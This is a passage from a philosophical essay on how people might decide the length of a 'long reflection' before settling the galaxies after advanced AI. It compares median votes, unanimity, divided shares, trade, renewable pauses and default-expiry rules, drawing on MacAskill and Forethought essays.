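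So ten people could impose a wait of 100,000 years on 90 who want 300 at most, by naming a large enough number. Nobody can gain by misreporting their wishes when the median is used, if everyone has one favourite length and likes other lengths less the further they are from it. Someone who wants 30 years gains nothing by asking for a million, because 30 is already above the median. The median is therefore an exception to what MacAskill told the Future of Life Institute in the interview where he suggested a million years, that people can manipulate basically any voting system by misrepresenting what they want. The median here, five years, would also beat any other length in a straight vote, because 70 people prefer it to no wait and 60 prefer it to anything longer.

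The median doesn't reflect how much people care. If a year too many or too few were equally bad for everyone, five years would still be the best choice, since a sixth year would displease 60 people and please 40. But if the 40 cared twice as much about each year, their wishes would count as 80 against 60, and the best choice would be 30 years. MacAskill favours adding up strengths of preference in this way. He argues that a rational, self-interested person would choose this method if she didn't know who in society she would be. He also admits that strengths are hard to compare. If one person prefers coffee and another prefers tea, their choices don't show whose preference is stronger.

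If everyone must consent to continue, there is no waiting period, since 30 people would refuse on the first day. This rule protects people from waiting against their will, which matters most if the delay also holds up something they need, such as a treatment for ageing. Requiring everyone's consent to stop makes the wait endless, since ten people would always refuse. The argument for this second rule is that stopping too early can't be undone, because nobody can call the ships back, while an unwanted year of waiting is over after a year. But it would let ten people overrule the other 90 forever, which is what Hanson feared a small group might do.

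A society that waited for unanimity could find its members disagreeing more as they reflected. *Convergence and Compromise* (2025), an essay by MacAskill and Fin Moorhouse for the strategy research organization Forethought, compares reflection to walking. Two people who start at the same spot and each walk ten metres will still be close together, but if they walk 100 miles in slightly different directions, they will end up far apart. People today have done very little moral reflection, which may be the only reason they agree as much as they do. If there is no moral truth for them to converge on, even two people who both decide that only pleasure matters may disagree about which of countless possible experiences are best.

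### Giving people their own schedules

People need a common waiting period only for decisions they have to make together. MacAskill suggests dividing the universe and letting people trade. This would split much of the decision about the galaxies into separate decisions, which each owner could make when she was ready.

If the 100 people receive equal shares of the galaxies, each can reflect for as long as she wants, and nobody has to find an average. Thirty people send ships immediately. In total, 60 have decided after five years, 80 after 30 years, and 90 after 300. The last ten never decide, so the expansion of the universe eventually carries their galaxies out of reach, but they lose only what they chose not to use.

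People would still have to share some decisions, starting with the division itself. MacAskill wasn't sure that anyone could enforce it into the distant future, although he thought there were some arguments that people could. Forethought's *Persistent Path-Dependence* explains that if star systems are much easier to defend than to capture, the first allocation could instead last indefinitely, apart from gifts and trades. If whoever reached a star system first could keep it, the most powerful groups at the time would end up with nearly everything. If governments auctioned the stars, the richest bidders would. Even equal shares for everyone alive would leave nothing for a child born a year later, unless somebody gave her some.

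People would also need common rules about what owners may do. An owner might want to create digital servants that never complain because she has designed them to enjoy the work. Someone who thinks this is terrible will still object if it happens in somebody else's galaxy. A shared waiting period would therefore still help people decide how to divide the galaxies and what no owner may do with them. These questions are narrower than what the best future would be, so people might want less time for them and should be asked about them separately.

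Equal shares may also be a poor fit because people care about different places. *Stratified Utopia*, an online essay, proposes giving everyday values the resources near Earth and more far-reaching values the distant galaxies. A man who likes parties and wants his family to be safe would not be much happier to learn that the universe is ten times bigger than he thought, but a woman who wants as much happiness as possible to exist would be delighted. *Stratified Utopia* suggests that if he gets the region around Earth and she gets the rest, each could have about 99% of what they want.

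This would help with the disagreement over length if the people who care about distant galaxies also want to reflect for longest, which may well be true. The same essay suggests that people with everyday values are less interested in extreme idealization, since someone who wants to protect their family would resist any reflection that might weaken that wish. People could then settle most questions about Earth quickly and leave the distant galaxies to those who want centuries to think about them.

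The essay considers dividing the future by time, with everyday values getting the first million years and other values getting everything afterwards. It recommends dividing by space instead, because under a division by time, the descendants of people with everyday values would eventually be told that their time was up. A fixed date for ending reflection has a similar problem, since people who wanted to reflect for longer would have to hand over galaxies they were still thinking about.

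A division by distance still has to happen at some point during the reflection, and dividing early might be unfair. The man who likes parties might come to care about distant galaxies after a century of thought, but by then he would have given up his share of them. Dividing the galaxies gradually, or keeping some in reserve, would protect him and leave everyone else only slightly worse off.

### Whether trade can make up for too little reflection

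Letting people reflect for as long as they like doesn't mean they will reflect. MacAskill and Moorhouse imagine someone buying a birthday present for his partner. He might suspect that after countless years of ethical reflection he would want to spend the money differently, perhaps because he could no longer justify putting his partner's interests above a stranger's. Most people in his position would buy the present anyway.

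MacAskill and Moorhouse suspect that most people today would find the idea of reflecting on what is good confusing or senseless, expect reflection not to change their minds, or see their idealized selves as alien and undesirable. Advice from a superintelligent AI might not help much. People could choose advisers who share their outlook and ask them only how to act on it, as politicians do now. Even if an adviser told people what they would believe after a million years of thought, it might mean as little to them as online privacy would to a Sumerian priest in 2500 BCE. These are guesses, not survey results, but they fit the 30 people in the example who want no waiting period.

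If those 30 people use their own shares without reflecting, they get what they wanted, so this isn't necessarily a problem for an anti-realist unless they care how those shares are used. Anyone who does care can try to address it through trade, among other ways.

MacAskill and Moorhouse give the example of a multi-millionaire who wants every Roman coin with a portrait of Julius Caesar. He owns a small fraction of the world's wealth, but he can buy most of the coins because their owners care about them less than he does. Similarly, a minority who cared about the welfare of digital minds could pay everyone else to treat those minds well, provided this were only a small sacrifice for the others.

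Differences in impatience are a source of conflict, but they would also make trade easier. A woman who discounts the future by 3% a year would give up her distant galaxies for almost anything she could have now, so a patient man could offer her some of his resources on Earth for them. If many people made such trades, most of the distant galaxies would end up with patient owners, who could think for centuries before using them.

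But patient owners may not be wise. A man might be willing to wait a million years for galaxies so that he can fill them with shrines to himself. Trade also helps less when people want the same galaxies for conflicting purposes. Two religious groups might agree that the universe should be full of worship, but if they worship different gods, they have little to offer each other. Each could probably trade more successfully with someone who mainly cared about preserving nature.

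Threats are a more serious danger. Suppose Bob cares deeply about animals and Alice doesn't. She could threaten to mistreat huge numbers of them unless he gives her some of his galaxies. Bob is then worse off than if Alice had never existed, whether or not he agrees. MacAskill and Moorhouse warn that if bad things outweigh good ones, even a few threats that people carried out could destroy most of the future's value. They say they haven't studied threats in depth, and few people write about them publicly, since just learning about the subject can make threats more likely.

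They still think some combination of partial agreement and trade is the most likely route to a future that achieves most of what it could, if the right conditions hold. Power would have to be spread widely enough for people with good values to have something to trade. The majority would also have to not ban what minorities value most. An impatient majority that doesn't care about the distant galaxies could block a good trade by deciding what happens to all of them at once.

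Trade gives people a reason to settle some matters before they have finished reflecting. A homeowner can insure her house only while she and the insurer don't know whether lightning will strike it. Forethought's *Should We Lock in Post-AGI Agreements Under Uncertainty?* (2026) applies this to two great powers, each with an even chance of gaining control of nearly all future resources through AI. Each has 10 units of resources now and will have 10,000 if it wins and 1 if it loses. If every tenfold increase is worth the same to them, the gamble is as good as a guaranteed 100 units:

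√(10,000 × 1) = 100

An agreement to split the resources evenly would give each of them 5,000 units, which is far better. Once they know who will win, the winner no longer has a reason to share.

A long period in which nobody makes binding agreements could therefore prevent the fair division that separate schedules depend on. Early agreements are also risky, because people make them with less knowledge and the winner may later break them. Giving them an expiry date or limiting them to certain resources would reduce the harm if they proved unwise. People could also agree early about how to divide the galaxies and decide later how to use them.

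### People who have hardly thought about it

All of these rules count everyone's wish about reflection equally, including the wishes of people who have never reflected much. Wei Dai raised this problem with Armstrong, who had sketched a way for an AI to work out a person's values from the person's own meta-preferences. Dai would have been less worried about using it on someone like MacAskill, who tries to work out his values by doing philosophy. But Dai thought that many people have terrible meta-preferences, and that if there are moral truths, relying on those meta-preferences could lead to a terrible outcome. Somebody would then have to be paternalistic about how people reflect.

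Armstrong replied that when people's meta-preferences seem bad, he would give more weight to their ordinary preferences. He accepted that ignorant but confident meta-preferences were a problem that still needed work. For example, a man who has never listened to anyone who disagrees with him might be sure that his moral opinions could never be improved. His love for his children is probably a better guide to what he wants than his belief about his moral opinions.

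An anti-realist can't fully share Dai's worry, since she doesn't think the man is missing a moral truth. She can still object to counting his wish for no waiting period if it depends on a mistake he would recognize himself, such as thinking that the ships will be able to turn back or that a wait would delay his mother's medical treatment. If he corrects these mistakes and still wants no wait, his wish should count as much as a philosopher's. Ignoring it would base the length on philosophers' wishes rather than people's.

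This suggests giving people a short time to think, such as the weekend of discussion in Dallas, before asking them for a length. A weekend might change the results a lot. If 11 of the 30 people who want five years came to want 30, the median would rise to 30 years, and if 21 of the 70 who want to wait came to want no wait, it would fall to zero. Because the median could change so easily, it is a poor basis for fixing the whole length in advance.

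### Short periods that people can renew

A group can agree to a short period and decide later whether to extend it, as MacAskill (2025) suggests in *Bootstrapping to viatopia*. In one of his examples, the leading country in AI pauses the most advanced development for a month. If that isn't enough, its leaders add another month, and then perhaps several more.

In his other example, the leading country invites representatives from every country to a constitutional convention once AI is as capable as humans and acts as intended. The representatives have one month to write a constitution covering matters such as who may use resources in space and what rights AIs should have. If they aren't ready, they can adopt a temporary constitution for a year and then negotiate again.

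MacAskill doesn't say how long the reflection would last. He thinks people might finish within months, or might need thousands of years if they wanted to do all the reflection themselves rather than defer to AI advisers. The length would then depend on how many people want to work out the answer themselves.

Deferring also requires a trustworthy adviser. Dai points out that AIs might give very different answers to different people. If representatives each consulted their own AI, they could all finish in a month, confident of different conclusions, and they would still have to negotiate.

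The main attraction of renewal is that people only have to agree to a short period at the start. Those who want no wait might accept a month, although they would never agree to 300 years. MacAskill thinks a leading country might be able to pause for a month on its own without losing its lead. By the end of the month, people would also have better AI advice and a better idea of what they still need to learn. After even a little reflection, the people in charge might see that they need much more.

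MacAskill calls the aim of all this viatopia. Forethought's *Viatopia* (2026) defines it as an intermediate stage that puts society on course for one of the best futures it could have, even if nobody can yet describe that future. Similarly, a teenager who doesn't know what she wants to do with her life can still see that a good education will keep her options open. MacAskill regards the long reflection as one possible form of viatopia, but not the only one.

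He contrasts it with two other approaches. One is to design a perfect society and aim for it. Later generations have usually found such designs appalling. The other is to solve the most urgent problems one at a time. He thinks this would give people too little guidance during the transition to superintelligence, when they would face many huge problems at once and have to choose, for instance, between curing diseases sooner and becoming wiser first. His provisional list of what a viatopia needs includes a low risk of catastrophe, the ability to coordinate and trade, many futures that are still possible, and debates in which better arguments tend to win.

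A society could meet all of these conditions without a fixed waiting period. It could let people have new medicines, build cities and settle the nearer planets, and postpone only the choices that would close off many futures. Viatopia is therefore a better fit than any waiting period for the wish to remain free to change course. But a society on track for a near-best future still has to reach it, and people who disagree about when to leave viatopia would also need a rule for deciding that.

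### Who would extend the period, and who would end it

If people's wishes never changed, renewal would make no difference. Suppose the 100 people vote every year on whether to continue, and a simple majority decides. For the first five years, 70 vote to continue. Then 60 vote to stop, so the period lasts five years, which is the median of the lengths people wanted. Renewal can improve on this only if people learn something during the period that changes their votes.

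The people in charge might also extend the period for their own sake. MacAskill describes a world government whose leaders can keep themselves in power for ten years. They use that time to secure another 20 years, then use those to secure another 40. He calls this "lock-in escape velocity". It could lead to a permanent dictatorship even if nobody planned one at the start. If each term were twice as long as the last, the first ten would add up to 10,230 years.

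His pause could grow in the same way. If it began with a one-month term and each renewal lasted twice as long as the term before, its total length would also pass 10,000 years during the seventeenth term. Someone looking only at the dates couldn't tell whether people were reflecting carefully or their rulers were refusing to leave.

Well-meaning leaders might extend the period too. As *Persistent Path-Dependence* points out, power is useful for promoting almost anything a person values, and giving it up may seem reckless if a worse group could take over. During rapid progress in AI, leaders would also have good reasons to build surveillance systems, such as stopping people from making biological weapons, and could use those systems to stay in office. If technology let them live indefinitely, they would have much more to gain from staying in power.

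A reader of MacAskill's *Bootstrapping to viatopia* objected that the two processes are less alike than they look. Leaders who want power keep wanting it, so each success helps them towards the next. But people who are reflecting may change their minds about what they want, including whether to keep reflecting, so it is less clear why a little reflection should lead to more. The reader also noted that a series of constitutions that each last longer than the one before might itself be a gradual slide into lock-in, first for a month, then a year, and so on.

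That objection is right about the constitutions, but people could check what a renewal would do. A renewal keeps options open if it postpones irreversible choices and leaves people free to replace their leaders, but it removes some if it also extends the leaders' terms or makes the next renewal harder to refuse. People could reduce this danger by having someone other than the leaders decide on renewals, such as a new random sample of citizens each time, after a few days of discussion.

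The opposite danger is an impatient majority. At the five-year vote, 60 people could end the period and send ships everywhere, even if the other 40 wanted to wait longer. Those 40 would have no later chance to win the argument. With separate shares, the 60 could use 60% of the distant galaxies and leave the rest untouched while the minority kept reflecting on what to do with them.

People who want faster technological progress may also refuse the first month because, as another reader warned, they might see a short pause as a slippery slope to a very long one. Supporters would make the month harder to get if they advertised that it could become a century. The reader didn't think supporters should hide this, and hiding it would be a bad start for a process that depends on trust. A better answer would be to ensure that the pause really could end.

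### Ending by default or continuing by default

Every renewable period needs a rule for what happens if people can't agree. It can either end unless enough of them vote to renew it, or continue unless enough vote to end it. The table gives the length for the 100 people in the example, assuming their wishes stay the same.

| Votes needed to overturn the default | Ends by default | Continues by default |
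|---|---|---|
| More than half | 5 years | 5 years |
| Two-thirds | 5 years | 30 years |
| Three-quarters | 0 | 30 years |
| Nine-tenths | 0 | 300 years |
| Everyone | 0 | Forever |

With a simple majority, the default makes no difference. It matters more as the required majority grows, and if unanimity is required, the period is either the shortest or the longest that anyone wants, depending on the default.

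In Forethought's *How to Make the Future Better* (2025), MacAskill proposes that major new laws and institutions should generally expire after a set time, such as 20 years, unless people reauthorize them. He cites Thomas Jefferson, who argued that every constitution naturally expires after 19 years because "the earth belongs always to the living generation". The limit could also depend on how much computation people and AIs had done, which would make sense if AI sped up thinking so much that 20 years became a very long time.

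His example of a temporary commitment that worked is Intelsat, an international project to build the first global network of communications satellites. Its members began with interim agreements, started to negotiate permanent ones after five years, and brought those into force four years later. Countries other than the United States joined partly because they knew the first terms were temporary. People who want no waiting period might likewise be easier to persuade if they knew the first terms were temporary.

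But letting a waiting period expire by default can have irreversible results. People can replace an expired constitution, but if a ban on sending ships expires because negotiators couldn't agree in time, somebody may launch the next morning, and nobody can undo that. MacAskill himself suggests that new space laws could make travel beyond the solar system conditional on international agreement, which would keep a ban in place until countries agreed to lift it.

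It is probably best to use both defaults. The ban on irreversible launches could continue until a majority voted to lift it, while the institutions enforcing it expired every few years unless voters renewed them. Then leaders couldn't stay in office, and ships couldn't launch, just because a vote had deadlocked. Someone would still have to enforce the ban while an expired institution was being replaced. A temporary caretaker could do this, as long as it couldn't extend its own term.

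### What authority present wishes have over later ones

Renewal leaves most of the length to people's later wishes, but reflection may change how much they want to reflect. Suppose that a group starts out wanting to wait five years. For each year they spend reflecting, the total length they want changes by *g* years. They stop when the time they have spent equals the length they now want, which happens after

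5/(1 − *g*) years

| Change in the length they want, for each year of reflection | When they stop |
|---|---|
| Half a year less | After 3.3 years |
| No change | After 5 years |
| Half a year more | After 10 years |
| 0.9 years more | After 50 years |
| 0.99 years more | After 500 years |
| One year more, or above | Never |

All of these people begin with the same wish, but a small difference in how reflection affects them determines whether they stop after 50 years, after 500 or never. If reflection makes people want more reflection quickly enough, even those who first wanted five years will never stop. Their present wishes support the first few years, but don't clearly support the further reflection they come to want later.

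Whether later people know better depends on why they changed their minds. If a woman wants another ten years because she has discovered a terrible mistake in her plans, her earlier self would probably have been glad to hear of it. If she wants them because she grew up in a society that admires reflection above everything else, or because she earns her living by organizing it, her earlier self might see no reason to agree. She would vote the same way in either case, so counting votes can't distinguish between these reasons.

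An anti-realist can deal with some of this by asking people now which later changes they would accept. People might agree to extend the period whenever reflection had recently uncovered a serious mistake, but not merely because they had become used to it. They might also want to hear from people who had left the discussion and gone back to ordinary work. These conditions are also present wishes, and they show more about what people want than a number of years does.

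However, later people may reject the conditions, and the present generation can't make them comply and, Jefferson would say, has no right to. On his principle, people alive today may start a waiting period but can't fix its length for their great-grandchildren. The same principle counts against sending the ships, because no later generation could vote to undo a launch.

Taken strictly, Jefferson's principle would forbid every generation from settling the galaxies, which would leave them empty for all later generations. Under a weaker version, which seems more reasonable, people should avoid binding later generations unless waiting would harm those generations more than the decision would. A generation that accepted this version would give more weight to a renewable wait than to an immediate launch, because later generations could end the wait.

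An anti-realist needn't accept even the weaker version. If the present generation cared only about its own plans for the galaxies, its wishes would give later people no say, and it might prefer to launch before they could interfere. Most parents probably don't feel this way about their children. But the case for letting later people's wishes decide depends on how many people want that now, so it would be worth asking them directly.
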